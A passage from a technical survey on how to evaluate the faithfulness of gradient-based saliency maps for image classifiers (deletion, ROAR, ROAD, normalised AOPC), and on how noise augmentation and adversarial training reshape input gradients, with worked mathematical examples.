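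The two tests can rank the same method very differently. *EvalAttAI* (Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) compared six attribution methods on a standard CIFAR-10 network. Integrated Gradients came first on deletion and last on insertion, while the reverse was true of Grad-CAM, which builds its map from the gradients at one of the network's layers. Nielsen and colleagues doubt that either test is reliable.

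How spread out a map is may explain some of this. According to *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), sharp maps do better on deletion, while spread-out maps do better on insertion because they bring in more secondary information. The paper argues for deletion over insertion, since deletion starts from the real image and insertion starts from an arbitrary image far from it. Adversarial training tends to concentrate the gradient on fewer pixels, so it could improve a deletion score and worsen an insertion score without changing faithfulness. *How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?* (2022) shows a photograph of a drumstick for which the robust network's map scores better on deletion (0.01 against 0.03) and the standard network's map scores better on insertion.

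Redundant features cause a different problem. Suppose the output is 0.7 if x₁ or x₂ is present, plus 0.3 if x₃ or x₄ is present. Removing x₁ alone has no effect because x₂ is still there, and even the best removal order scores only 0.6. A photograph of two dogs could behave the same way if either dog alone is enough for the label.

*Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) points out that a high insertion score shows that the chosen pixels are enough to produce the prediction, but not that the network processes them through the same internal pathway it uses for the intact image.

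### The effect of the replacement value

Covering parts of a photograph with black squares can lower the network's output either because it removes information or because the altered image is unlike anything in an ordinary training set. The deletion curve does not separate these two causes. *Discriminative Feature Attributions* (Bhalla, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2023) gives the example of a classifier that tells cows from camels. Painting the sky a uniform colour may drastically change the prediction, even though the sky was irrelevant, because the network has never seen such an image.

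The replacement value can change which method ranks first. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) cites earlier experiments in which the deletion and insertion rankings of six attribution methods varied with this value. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) rated the reliability of one removal metric on satellite images. The metric scored 0.75 when the least relevant regions were removed first and filled with the mean value. When the most relevant regions were removed first, it scored 0.64 with the mean value, 0.61 with black and 0.58 with uniform random values. The paper suggests that the order matters because large parts of a satellite image often carry similar information, so removing the most relevant part barely changes the prediction.

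*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) notes in a case study of breast MRI scans that results also depend on patch size and on whether the predicted class or the true class is tracked. The two classes differ whenever the network is wrong, and some networks are wrong more often than others.

### Remove and retrain

If the trouble is that the network has never seen masked images, one can train a network on them. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) proposed this test under the name ROAR, for "remove and retrain":

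1. Train a network and compute its attribution for every training and test image.
2. In each image, overwrite the highest-ranked t% of the pixels.
3. Train a new network on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images.

The procedure is repeated for several values of t, with five training runs for each method and value. Suppose the original accuracy is 90%, and a new network trained after removing a random 30% of the pixels reaches 80%. If a network trained after removing the 30% with the largest gradients reaches only 65%, those pixels were more informative than random ones. If it reaches 85%, they were less informative than random ones.

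Retraining deals with the problem of unfamiliar images. In a test on artificial data, where the ranking put the informative features last, accuracy stayed level until 75% of the features had been removed and only the informative ones were left to remove. But redundancy is still a problem, because accuracy may not fall until every copy of a feature has been removed.

The shape of the mask can also reveal the image's class. *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2024) describes how masking pixels according to the image's content can add new shape information. If an attribution picks out exactly the strokes of a handwritten 7, overwriting them leaves a hole in the shape of a 7. The new network can learn to recognize the digit from that hole, so its accuracy stays high and ROAR gives a correct attribution a low score.

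For explanation, the most important objection is that the network in step 3 is not the network from step 1. *GANMEX* (2020) observes that ROAR is therefore a better test of whether an explanation method identifies the dataset's key features than of whether it explains a particular model. Nielsen and colleagues object to retraining for the same reason.

### DiffROAR

Shah and colleagues adapted ROAR to test assumption (A), that larger gradients mark more relevant pixels. ROAR on its own looks only at the top of the ranking, whereas the assumption compares the top with the bottom. DiffROAR therefore makes two datasets from the same attribution. One keeps the k% of pixels with the highest ranks in each image and sets the others to zero, and the other keeps the k% with the lowest ranks. Then

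DiffROAR(k) = accuracy of a network retrained on the top k% − accuracy of a network retrained on the bottom k%.

If the two retrained networks reach 80% and 60% accuracy, DiffROAR is +20 percentage points. A random ranking scores zero in expectation. Shah and colleagues take a positive score as support for assumption (A) and a negative one as a violation. They vary k from 5% to 100% and average five runs at each level. Above 50% the two sets of pixels overlap, and at 100% they are identical, so small and medium values of k are the most informative.

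Because DiffROAR retrains networks, its score depends on the data as much as on the model being explained. In Yeh and colleagues' picture-and-caption experiment, one network ignored the caption. A perfectly faithful ranking for that network would put every picture pixel above every caption pixel, so at k = 50% DiffROAR would compare a network trained on pictures with one trained on captions. If those networks reached the 90% and 98% accuracy that Yeh and colleagues measured for picture-reading and caption-reading networks, the score would be −8 points, and DiffROAR would count a perfect explanation as a violation.

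Shah and colleagues acknowledge that a key shortcoming of remove-and-retrain tests is the lack of known ground truth on real data. Like ROAR, DiffROAR selects which pixels to mask based on image content, so the pattern of zeros may carry information about the class in either dataset.

### Filling gaps by interpolation

ROAD, short for "remove and debias", avoids retraining by making the removed pixels less conspicuous. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) introduced it. It replaces each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise. Where neighbours are missing too, it solves for all of them together. In a row of four pixels with values 0.2, ?, ?, 0.8, for example, the two unknowns a and b must satisfy

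a = (0.2 + b)/2 and b = (a + 0.8)/2,

which gives a = 0.4 and b = 0.6. The row becomes a gentle ramp instead of having a black gap in the middle, and the outline of the mask is much harder to see.

When removed pixels were filled in this way, retraining made little difference to the ranking of the eight attribution methods tested. The rank correlation between the results with and without retraining was 0.84 when the most relevant pixels were removed first and 0.94 when the least relevant were removed first. This supports using ROAD to rank methods in place of ROAR, since it needs less computation, but it doesn't show that the scores of two different networks are comparable.

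Interpolation can also fail to remove anything. If the original row was already 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, deleting the middle two pixels and filling them in gives back almost the same image, so the output will barely change even if the network relies heavily on those pixels. ROAD is therefore better at measuring reliance on features that can't be predicted from neighbouring pixels, such as edges and texture, than reliance on an even patch of colour.

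Bhusal and colleagues combine ROAD with the area score, call the result ROAD-AOPC, and use it to compare standard and adversarially trained networks.

### Infidelity and small steps

Infidelity is the average squared error in the output changes that an attribution predicts, so it depends on the sizes of the attributions and not just their order. For example, if the predicted drop in output under a perturbation is 2 and the actual drop is 1, the squared error is 1.

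The user's choice of distribution for the perturbation I largely determines which explanation scores best. Yeh and colleagues prove that if I sets one feature at a time to zero, the best explanation, multiplied by the input, equals the drop in output from removing each feature alone. If I is the whole difference between the image and a baseline, an explanation is best if its predicted changes add up to the total change in output, as they do for Integrated Gradients. For images, they suggest removing random squares rather than scattered single pixels, which carry little information that their neighbours don't.

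Infidelity also depends on the scale of the network's output. Dividing all the logits by ten reduces the drops in the example to 0.2 and 0.1, and the squared error falls from 1 to 0.01. A training method that shrinks the gradient can therefore lower infidelity without reducing the gradient's relative error.

A simple remedy is to divide the error by the average squared actual drop. Both versions of the network then score 1. In this example, the gradient therefore does no better than an attribution that is zero everywhere, which also scores 1 because it predicts no change and its error equals the actual drop.

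Nielsen and colleagues proposed a test called EvalAttAI that avoids removal altogether. It adds a small multiple of the attribution map a to the image, over and over,

x_{s+1} = x_s + 0.1a,

and treats a steeper fall in accuracy as evidence of greater faithfulness. The images stay closer to the originals than in a deletion test. But a map can do well here simply because it is a good direction in which to attack the network, which gives the plain gradient an advantage. Adversarial training teaches a network to resist small changes in exactly such directions, so a shallower fall could reflect its robustness and not a less faithful map.

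### Data with known informative features

A more direct approach is to build the dataset so that the experimenter knows where the information is. Shah and colleagues did this with BlockMNIST, which pairs a digit with an uninformative pattern. Bhalla and colleagues define the general case, in which an image consists of a signal and a distractor. The signal is the smallest part of the image that predicts the label as well as the whole image does, and the distractor alone does not predict the label. If camels always stand on sand in the data, the sand counts as part of the signal.

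The score is then the share of the highest-ranked pixels that fall within the signal. Suppose an image has 100 pixels, 20 of them in the signal. If 15 of the 20 highest-ranked pixels are in the signal, the attribution scores 75%. A random ranking would average 20%.

The experimenter knows what the data contain but not necessarily what the network uses. If only one region is informative, an accurate network must use at least part of it, but may also respond to the distractor. Training on clean images does not particularly discourage a network from responding to a black patch in the sky. If editing the sky changes the network's output, a gradient that highlights the sky is faithful to the network.

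Bhalla and colleagues prove a related result for attribution methods that search for the smallest set of pixels that preserves the network's output. These methods recover the signal if the network is an ideal predictor, the network is robust to erasing the distractor, and the signal has no redundant parts. They fail without that robustness. A poor overlap score could therefore mean either that the gradient misrepresents the network or that the network is sensitive to things that don't predict the label.

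One way to tell these apart is to edit the features and measure the network's response. With FunnyBirds, a synthetic dataset from Hesse and colleagues, the experimenter deletes one part of a bird at a time to see which parts matter to the classifier. Cartoon birds and digits are much simpler than photographs, so a gradient that passes the test on them may fail on ImageNet.

### Comparing different networks

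When one attribution method is used to compare two networks, differences between the networks' quirks affect the result, whereas methods compared on a single network are all subject to the same quirks. The 2015 paper that introduced AOPC describes the area between the two removal curves as an indicator of the quality of the heatmap, the classifier, and the way the test removes information.

Edin and colleagues show that the problem arises even with perfect explanations. They compare the linear model f₁ with a second one,

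f₂ = 0.1x₂ + 0.7x₃ + 0.2x₄.

Both models output 1 when all the features are 1. The correct ranking scores 0.75 for f₁ and 0.90 for f₂, and the scores differ only because f₂ gets most of its output from a single feature. Interactions between features also affect the score. If a model outputs 0.7 when x₁ and x₂ are both present, plus 0.3 when x₃ and x₄ are both present, the best order scores 0.925. If either feature in a pair is enough to produce that pair's output, the best order scores only 0.6. So if adversarial training makes a network rely on fewer pixels, its AOPC can rise even if its gradient is no more faithful.

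Confidence has a similar effect. Suppose two networks each have two classes, and the second network's logits are always half the first's. The networks always make the same prediction and rank the pixels in the same order. The table shows how the probability of the predicted class changes when removing pixels lowers the first network's logit gap from 4 to 2, or from 4 to 0.

| Removal | Drop in first network | Drop in second network |
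|---|---|---|
| Mild (gap falls from 4 to 2) | 0.98 − 0.88 = 0.10 | 0.88 − 0.73 = 0.15 |
| Severe (gap falls from 4 to 0) | 0.98 − 0.50 = 0.48 | 0.88 − 0.50 = 0.38 |

The second network looks more faithful under mild removal and less faithful under severe removal, although the explanations are equally good. The scores therefore depend on calibration, which is how well a network's confidence matches its accuracy. For this reason, Hesse and colleagues conclude that incremental deletion is not suited to comparing models.

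Networks also differ in how they respond to masking. A network trained on noisy images may lose little confidence when black squares cover part of an image, while a standard network may lose confidence whichever pixels are masked. That would raise the standard network's AOPC for every ranking, including a random one. Training can greatly change a network's response to masks. Hesse and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on images with random patches missing, then tested it on images with the single most damaging patch deleted. Its accuracy on these rose from 41.9% to 54.0%, while its accuracy on intact images rose by only 0.8 points.

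If the test tracks accuracy instead of probability, the result also depends on the network's starting accuracy. A ten-class network that starts at 90% can lose 80 points before it reaches chance (10%), while one that starts at 80% can lose only 70.

ROAR and DiffROAR avoid some of these problems because they judge every attribution by the accuracy of newly trained networks rather than the confidence of the network under study. However, the new networks may use features that the original ignored. This is a particular concern with robust networks, which may have learned not to rely on features that a network retrained in the ordinary way would use.

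### Normalising the scores

Edin and colleagues propose to rescale each network's AOPC by the range that it can reach on the image in question:

NAOPC = (AOPC − lower limit) / (upper limit − lower limit).

The lower and upper limits are the lowest and highest AOPC that any order of removal can produce. They are 0.50 and 0.75 for f₁, and 0.35 and 0.90 for f₂. The correct ranking now scores 1 for both models.

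This could change a comparison between a standard and a robust network, as in the following example with invented numbers. The lower limits are zero to keep the arithmetic simple.

| | Standard network | Robust network |
|---|---|---|
| Raw AOPC | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Largest average drop that any ranking can produce | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Raw AOPC divided by the largest drop | 0.50 | 0.75 |

The standard network's gradient looks more faithful when raw scores are compared. The order reverses when each score is divided by the highest score possible for that network, because the robust network's gradient reaches three quarters of its maximum and the standard network's reaches half.

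The lower limits can reverse the ranking again. With lower limits of 0.05 for the standard network and 0.25 for the robust one, their normalised scores are 0.40/0.85 = 0.47 and 0.05/0.15 = 0.33. Dividing by the largest drop alone is therefore unreliable.

In practice the limits vary a lot. On short Yelp reviews, Edin and colleagues found an upper limit of about 0.3 for one text classifier and 0.8 for another. Normalising usually changed the ranking of the models much more than the ranking of the attribution methods. On a dataset of news articles, with the most important words removed first, the rank correlation between raw and normalised scores was 0.25 for models and 0.90 for methods. The model ranking often changed less than this, and for film reviews the correlation was 0.93. Edin and colleagues identified eleven studies at leading venues that compare unnormalised AOPC across models, including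 some about training methods meant to make models more interpretable. They suggested that such results may need to be re-examined.

These experiments used only text. Finding the exact limits requires trying every order of removal, and 12 words have about 479 million orders. A beam search needs less computation. It builds orders one feature at a time and keeps only the best B partial orders at each step, which takes about B × N² runs of the network for N features. With B = 5, a 32 by 32 image would need about 5 million runs if each pixel were a feature, but only 1,280 if the image were divided into 16 patches. The news dataset needed B = 1,000, and a small beam may not be enough for images.

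Normalisation also does not solve the problem of unfamiliar images. The upper limit comes from a search for the most damaging removals, and in a standard network these could be masks that disrupt the network for reasons largely unrelated to the information they hide.

### Comparing ranks instead of drops

Hesse and colleagues divide the image into patches, delete each patch on its own, and record the drop in the logit of the target class. They then compute the Spearman rank correlation between these drops and the total attribution in each patch. The correlation is 1 if ranking the patches by drop and by attribution gives the same order, and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other. If there are four patches and the two orders differ only by a swap of the second and third, the correlation is 0.8. Dividing all the network's logits by ten shrinks the drops but keeps their order, so the correlation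 is still 0.8. A difference in logit scale between two networks therefore has no effect on the comparison.

They first fine-tune the network on images, half of which have one random patch missing, so that images with deleted patches resemble its training data. The patch's position doesn't depend on the image or its label, so it cannot leak the class as ROAR's masks can. The same fine-tuned network can be used to evaluate every attribution method.

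Fine-tuning considerably changed how the networks respond to missing patches, which is what the test measures. Hesse and colleagues infer that little else changed, because accuracy on intact images moved by at most 1.3 points in the models tested. For an adversarially trained network, 30 epochs of ordinary fine-tuning might also undo some of the robustness that made it worth studying. Deleting single patches also misses redundancy, as in the example with two dogs, where removing either one changes nothing.

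### Controls for a fair comparison

Random rankings for each network show how much of the drop comes from masking itself. Nielsen and colleagues divide each network's accuracy curve by its curve for a random map. This helps but doesn't remove every difference between networks. A random order averages 0.625 for both f₁ and f₂, but the correct ranking beats it by 0.125 for one and 0.275 for the other. Comparing models also requires the upper limit or a rank-based measure.

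Bhusal and colleagues average their scores over 1,000 images that every network classifies correctly. This prevents less accurate networks from being judged on incorrect predictions, but it also favours easy images, which may not represent the rest. Hesse and colleagues make a similar complaint about an earlier study that used only the 250 images the model classified most confidently.

ROAR and DiffROAR repeat the retraining, but the networks under study also need to be trained several times, with different random seeds. Edin and colleagues warn that two networks with the same architecture and data can have different AOPC limits merely because their seeds differed. A gap between one standard and one robust network could also come from the seeds.

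Comparing scores from both orders of patch removal helps distinguish a faithful gradient from a fragile network. Suppose a fragile network scores 0.88 when the most important patches are removed first and 0.86 when the least important are removed first, while a steadier network scores 0.30 and 0.10. The gap between the orders is 0.20 for the steadier network, whose gradient separates the patches that matter from those that don't, but only 0.02 for the fragile network, which collapses whichever patches are removed. The first score alone would make the fragile network's gradient look far better.

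## How training with random noise changes the gradient

Noise augmentation changes the input gradient without computing it. Over many steps, training minimises the average loss over noisy copies of each training image, and that average depends on how steep and how curved the network's function is around the image.

### Small noise

Let H be the Hessian of the loss, the matrix of its second derivatives with respect to the inputs. For a small noise vector v,

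L(x + v) ≈ L(x) + ∇L · v + ½ Σᵢⱼ Hᵢⱼ vᵢ vⱼ.

The first-order term averages to zero, because for every draw of noise that raises the loss there is an equally likely opposite draw that lowers it by the same amount. The products vᵢvⱼ for two different inputs also average to zero, since the draws are independent, while vᵢ² averages σ². This leaves

E[L(x + v)] ≈ L(x) + (σ²/2) tr H,

where the trace, tr H, is the sum of the Hessian's diagonal entries.

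*Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance* (Wiemann, Melchior and Saydjari, 2026) reaches the same formula and contrasts Gaussian noise with impulse noise, which turns randomly chosen pixels black or white. Impulse noise moves pixels towards mid-grey on average, so a first-order term remains. This term is the product of the gradient and the average shift, and it can be negative. The paper interprets it as a penalty on the size of the gradient, which is generous because the gradient's norm only gives an upper bound on the term.

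With Gaussian noise the gradient seems to have dropped out altogether. It is still there, because the curvature of the loss depends on the slope of the network. Take a network with one output f(x), a target y and the loss ½(f(x) − y)². Differentiating twice with respect to each input and adding up gives

tr H = ‖∇f‖² + (f − y) ∇²f,

where ∇²f is the sum of the second derivatives of f. Small noise therefore adds (σ²/2)‖∇f‖², a penalty on the squared gradient norm, plus a residual term that depends on the error and the curvature.

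For a linear model, the residual term is zero and the formula is exact. For example, with weights (3, −4, 0) and σ = 0.1, noise adds ½ × 0.01 × 25 = 0.125 to the average loss, whatever the target. Training a linear model with noise is therefore the same as penalising the sum of its squared weights.

### When the residual term drops out

In a nonlinear network the residual term can be negative and has no lower bound, because the network could bend upwards ever more sharply wherever its output is below the target. Bishop argued that, to order σ², the term nevertheless disappears at the minimum. Without noise, the squared error is lowest when the output equals the average target for each input. Small noise shifts the best output by an amount proportional to σ², so the average of f − y is also of order σ². The residual term multiplies this by another factor of σ², so it is of order σ⁴.

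This works even when the individual errors are large. If 70% of the examples at some input have target 1 and the rest have target 0, the best output is 0.7. The errors are −0.3 and 0.7, and their average is 0.7 × (−0.3) + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0. But the argument needs small noise, plenty of data, and a network flexible enough to output the average target. It also applies only at the minimum, so the residual term can matter early in training or in a network that fits the data poorly.

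(Bishop prints an extra factor of ½ on the residual term, which makes no difference to his argument.)

### Cross-entropy and confident predictions

Classifiers normally use cross-entropy. With two classes, a single logit z and p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), the trace becomes

tr H = p(1 − p) ‖∇z‖² + (p − y) ∇²z.

Bishop drops the residual term for the same reason as before. In a ReLU network the term is zero anyway, as long as the noise keeps the input within one linear region. The factor p(1 − p) is new, and it is close to zero when the network is confident.

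Take the linear model with weights (3, −4, 0). At x = (1, 0.5, 2), p is 0.73 and the trace is 0.197 × 25 = 4.9. At x = (2, 0.25, 2), p is 0.993 and the trace is 0.17, about thirty times smaller, although the logit gradient is the same at both points. Doubling all the weights would double the logit gradient but reduce the trace at the second point to 0.005. So for inputs the network classifies confidently, training with very small noise puts almost no penalty on the logit gradient, which most attribution work uses.

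Larger noise can shrink the logit gradient. The second point is exactly 1 from the decision boundary, because its logit is 5 and the weights have length 5. Noise with σ = 0.1 would have to reach ten standard deviations to cross the boundary, which practically never happens. Noise with σ = 1 crosses it about 16% of the time, and each crossing adds a large loss when the network has large logits. Whether noise shrinks the logit gradient therefore depends on how σ compares with the distance between the classes.

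### Noise too large for the expansion

The Taylor expansion assumes that the slope and curvature at the clean input describe the function across the whole range of the noise. To test this assumption, suppose a model computes the rippled line f(t) = t + 0.1 sin(20t) and the training set has an example at t = 0 with target 0. The clean loss is zero, and at t = 0 f has slope 3 and second derivative zero, so the expansion gives an average loss of (σ²/2) × 9.

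| Noise σ | Average loss from the expansion | Exact average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.00045 | 0.00044 |
| 0.03 | 0.0041 | 0.0032 |
| 0.1 | 0.045 | 0.010 |

At σ = 0.1 the expansion is wrong by a factor of more than four. The ripple repeats every 0.31, so noise of this size often moves the input to points where the slope is far from 3.

For large noise there is a better way to find what training aims at. The network receives only the noisy input u = x + v, and many clean inputs could have produced it. Under squared loss, the best output is the average target, given u. If the clean inputs are evenly spread, the ones that could have produced u follow the same bell curve around u as the noise itself, and the best model is

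g(u) = E[f(u − v)],

where f is now the target function. This is the target blurred by the noise.

Blurring doesn't change a straight line, but it multiplies a sine wave of frequency ω by exp(−ω²σ²/2). The ripple has ω = 20, so noise with σ = 0.1 multiplies it by exp(−2), or 0.135. The best model becomes t + 0.0135 sin(20t), and its slope at 0 is 1.27 instead of 3. The table also shows the effect of training on clean inputs with the penalty (σ²/2)‖∇g‖² instead of noise. This penalty multiplies the ripple by 1/(1 + 400σ²).

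| Noise σ | Share of ripple left by noise | Share left by gradient penalty | Slope at 0 with noise | Fastest change in slope with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 40 |
| 0.01 | 0.980 | 0.962 | 2.96 | 39 |
| 0.05 | 0.607 | 0.500 | 2.21 | 24 |
| 0.1 | 0.135 | 0.200 | 1.27 | 5.4 |
| 0.2 | 0.0003 | 0.059 | 1.00 | 0.01 |

The two columns for the ripple differ even when the noise is tiny. At σ = 0.01, noise removes 2% of the ripple and the penalty removes 4%. This contradicts Bishop's claim that the two procedures have the same minimum to order σ². The residual term is negligible in value at the minimum, as he showed, but it still changes when the network's function changes, and this moves the minimum. His penalty is a good guide to the direction of the effect and a rougher guide to its size. (For linear models, the two agree exactly.)

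Blurring also limits how fast the gradient can change, which the penalty on its norm does not do directly. If the target is a probability between 0 and 1, the blurred target has a slope of at most 0.4/σ, and its gradient changes by at most about 0.48/σ² per unit of distance. Doubling σ therefore halves the first limit and quarters the second. So noise should make gradients smoother as well as smaller, at least for a network that closely approximates the blurred target. A ReLU network can only approximate it with linear pieces, and its gradient will still jump at the borders between them.

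Training images are not evenly spread, and this changes the result. Suppose all examples of class 0 are at x = −1 and all examples of class 1 are at x = 1. The best model of the noisy data then has the logit 2u/σ², whose slope is 2 with σ = 1, 8 with σ = 0.5, and 200 with σ = 0.1. More noise still flattens the logit, but when the noise is small, the logit can be very steep in the empty space between two well-separated classes.

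*Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds* (2025) provides a small experimental illustration of the softening. Its networks learned XOR, a task in which the label depends on whether two binary features differ. With more input noise in training, the outputs on clean inputs changed more gradually near the class boundaries, and larger regions had outputs close to 0.5. The curvature of the network's internal representation also fell, but this is a different quantity from the Hessian.

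### What noise leaves alone

The small-noise penalty gives every input direction the same weight. The gradients (3, 4) and (5, 0) both have a squared norm of 25 and incur the same penalty, so the penalty doesn't favour sparse gradients over spread-out ones. It also doesn't depend on where in the image the large values are. Shuffling the pixels of a saliency map would turn an outline of a dog into static without changing the norm. If noise-trained networks have tidier maps, the tidiness must come from how the penalty interacts with the data and the architecture.

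The trace is also an imperfect measure of smoothness. The function 5x₁² − 5x₂² has second derivatives of 10 and −10, which add up to a trace of zero, but its gradient changes by up to 10 per unit of distance.

Small noise has little effect because the penalty is proportional to σ². With a gradient norm of 5, noise of 0.1 adds 0.125 to a squared-error loss, and noise of 0.01 adds only 0.00125. The high dimension of images doesn't make the effect larger. Noise with σ = 0.1 moves a 32 by 32 colour image a distance of about 5.5, but almost all of it is at right angles to the gradient. The typical movement along the gradient is only 0.1. An adversary would move the image the whole distance along the gradient, so the effect of a worst-case perturbation is first-order in its size.

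Training with noise of any size also does not constrain the term shared by all logits that Srinivas and Fleuret pointed out, because that term does not affect the loss on noisy images either. The logit gradient of a noise-trained classifier could therefore still highlight a pixel that has no effect on the classifier's decisions.

### Noise in training and noise at test time

Smilkov and colleagues tested noise in training as an extension of SmoothGrad. They compared saliency maps for a small MNIST network and for Inception, a large ImageNet classifier, with noise added during training, at evaluation (SmoothGrad), at both stages, and at neither. Training with noise made the maps cleaner even without SmoothGrad, and combining the two gave the most coherent maps. The paper describes the two effects as additive.

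The blurring account predicts something like this, because training with noise blurs the function the network learns, and SmoothGrad blurs the learned function again when it averages the gradients. In the ripple example, noise of 0.1 at both stages leaves 0.135 × 0.135 = 0.018 of the ripple, and the slope at 0 falls to 1.04. However, Smilkov and colleagues judged the maps by eye. They did not measure the size or smoothness of the gradients, or check whether the highlighted pixels affected the predictions.

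Noise training and SmoothGrad both involve blurring, but the plain gradient of a noise-trained network describes the same network that makes the predictions on clean images. Sarpong and Commey note that a SmoothGrad map instead describes a blurred version of whatever network it is applied to.

Randomized smoothing is a third procedure, easily confused with the other two because of its name. It uses noise to make the prediction itself. It adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy with a base classifier, and returns the most common class. If that class wins by a large enough margin, one can prove that no perturbation below a certain length changes the prediction, which is the purpose of the method. Smoothing is applied at test time and works with any base classifier, though training the classifier with noise augmentation usually helps.

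A smoothed classifier's output depends on the share of noisy copies that the base network assigns to each class. An explanation of its predictions should therefore use the gradient of that share, not the base network's gradient at the clean image, which describes a different function. If the classifier averages probabilities instead of counting votes, the right gradient is the SmoothGrad average of the probability gradients over the noisy copies.

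Papers use different names for noise augmentation. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) lists "randomized smoothing" among its training methods, but the loss it gives for that method is the ordinary noise-augmentation loss. Its results for "randomized smoothing" are therefore evidence about training with noise.

### Penalising the gradient directly

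If noise works partly by penalising the gradient norm, one can also add the penalty to the loss and skip the noise. Bishop proposed this as a practical alternative, and Smilkov and colleagues suggested it as future work. The idea goes back to a 1992 method called double backpropagation. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, revived it for deep networks with the objective

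L(x) + λ ‖∇L(x)‖²,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. They trained small convolutional networks on MNIST, on house numbers from street photographs (SVHN), and on notMNIST, a set of letters in many fonts.

This direct penalty is close to the one that noise creates. In the two-class case it equals λ(p − y)²‖∇z‖², while noise gives (σ²/2)p(1 − p)‖∇z‖². If the network's probabilities match the true frequencies of the labels, the average of (p − y)² is p(1 − p), so the two penalties are equal on average when λ = σ²/2. On a single correctly classified example they can differ greatly. At p = 0.993, (p − y)² is 0.00004 and p(1 − p) is 0.0066, so the direct penalty shrinks even faster as the network becomes confident.

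Ross and Doshi-Velez found that stronger penalties gave smaller gradients, as the objective would suggest. The gradient norms also varied less from one image to another than in ordinary networks. When plotted as images, the gradients looked smoother and made more sense as local explanations, though they said they could not make quantitative claims about this. When the penalty weight λ was too large, the network learned slowly and its gradients for all classes became equal.

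They also ran a pilot study in which 11 people looked at digits that an attack had altered until the network changed its answer. On MNIST, participants agreed with the network's new answer for 16.4% of the images made against the penalised network and 2.0% of those made against an ordinary one. On SVHN, the figures were 46.3% and 40.0%. This suggests that following the penalised network's gradient changes an image in ways that people recognise, but the study tested resemblance, not faithfulness.

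One of their comparisons shows that a network can have a small loss gradient and still be easy to fool. Defensive distillation trains a second copy of a network on the softened probabilities of the first. On MNIST and notMNIST, the distilled networks had loss gradients so close to zero that a gradient-based attack usually left the images unchanged, but adversarial images made against other networks still fooled them. The gradients were small because the networks were extremely confident, and their predictions were as easy to change as before.

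Ross and Doshi-Velez object to smoothing gradient maps after training. If a network is sensitive to background pixels, averaging away their gradients hides that sensitivity. They preferred to change the network to remove it. This made training take a little more than twice as long per batch, because the optimiser has to differentiate the gradient itself. Noise augmentation, by contrast, adds almost no time to a training step.

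Another variant penalises how much the output changes under noise, λE‖f(x + v) − f(x)‖². For small noise, this is λσ² times the sum of the squared entries of the Jacobian (the table of derivatives of every output with respect to every input), also called its squared Frobenius norm. *Unrolled gradients in disguise* (2026) uses this relation to link noise injection with explicit penalties on the Jacobian. Because the variant compares the noisy output with the clean output instead of the label, it has no residual term to drop. But it is a different loss from noise augmentation, and a network could reduce it to zero by giving the same output for every image.

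### Measurements on noise-trained networks

Direct measurements of gradient size are scarcer than pictures of gradients, but Srinivas and colleagues measured a related property by testing how noise in training changes a classifier's sensitivity in different directions. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with increasing amounts of noise, using ten random seeds. At each test image, they used an autoencoder (a network that compresses and reconstructs images) to estimate the 128 directions, out of 3,072, in which natural images vary. They then perturbed the image at random, either within those directions or at right angles to them, and recorded the change in the output.

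With little or no noise in training, the networks were more sensitive to the unnatural perturbations than to the natural ones. As the noise increased, sensitivity to unnatural perturbations fell steadily while sensitivity to natural ones stayed about the same. Both fell only with heavy noise. Srinivas and colleagues attribute this to the cross-entropy term in the loss. A classifier needs to respond to the ways in which real images differ, so the cross-entropy rises if the classifier is flattened in those directions but not if it is flattened in others. An equal penalty on all directions can therefore have a very unequal effect, which may be why the gradients of such networks look more like objects. Srinivas and colleagues argue for this explanation but do not prove it, and the accuracy of the estimated directions depends on the autoencoder.

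Smoothness in the strict sense should be measured as the change in the gradient divided by its size, ‖∇f(x + v) − ∇f(x)‖ / ‖∇f(x)‖, because shrinking the gradient alone doesn't lower this ratio. *Efficiently Training Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (2022) reports the ratio for ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. For perturbations of length 0.001 to 0.1, it was about ten times lower in networks trained specifically for low curvature than in standard ones. Their smoothness did not come from noise augmentation, so the result shows that a large improvement is possible but not that noise achieves it.

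The kind of noise may also affect how the gradient maps look. Wiemann and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with occasional epochs of impulse noise. In their examples, the maps were concentrated on a few pixels before fine-tuning and spread over more of the main object afterwards. Smilkov and colleagues, who also judged by eye, had described the maps of their noise-trained networks as sharper. Both observations could hold if noise removes stray highlights while spreading the rest over the object, but neither group measured sparsity.

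In *Improving the Interpretability of fMRI Decoding using Deep Neural Networks*, McClure, Moraczewski and colleagues (2020) tested training with small random noise on artificial 32 by 32 images resembling maps of brain activity. The images belonged to three classes that differed in which small squares were active, so the researchers knew which pixels distinguished the classes. Training with noise did not significantly improve the match between those pixels and the gradient for the correct class, and it made the match worse for the gradients of the other classes.

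The added noise was probably too weak to produce an improvement. McClure and colleagues drew it from a sphere of radius 1, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.03 per pixel. The images already contained Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, so the added noise raised the variance by less than half a percent.

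## How adversarial training changes the gradient

Noise augmentation moves an image in random directions, most of which hardly affect the loss, while adversarial training searches for the direction that raises the loss most. When the allowed perturbation is small, that direction depends only on the input gradient, so the training objective implicitly penalizes the gradient.

### The first-order penalty

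When an image x changes by a small amount δ, the loss changes by about ∇L · δ. The adversary picks the δ that makes this product as large as possible while keeping ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. By the definition of the dual norm, the largest value is ε times the dual norm of ∇L, written ‖∇L‖_*. Therefore

max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + ε ‖∇L(x)‖_*.

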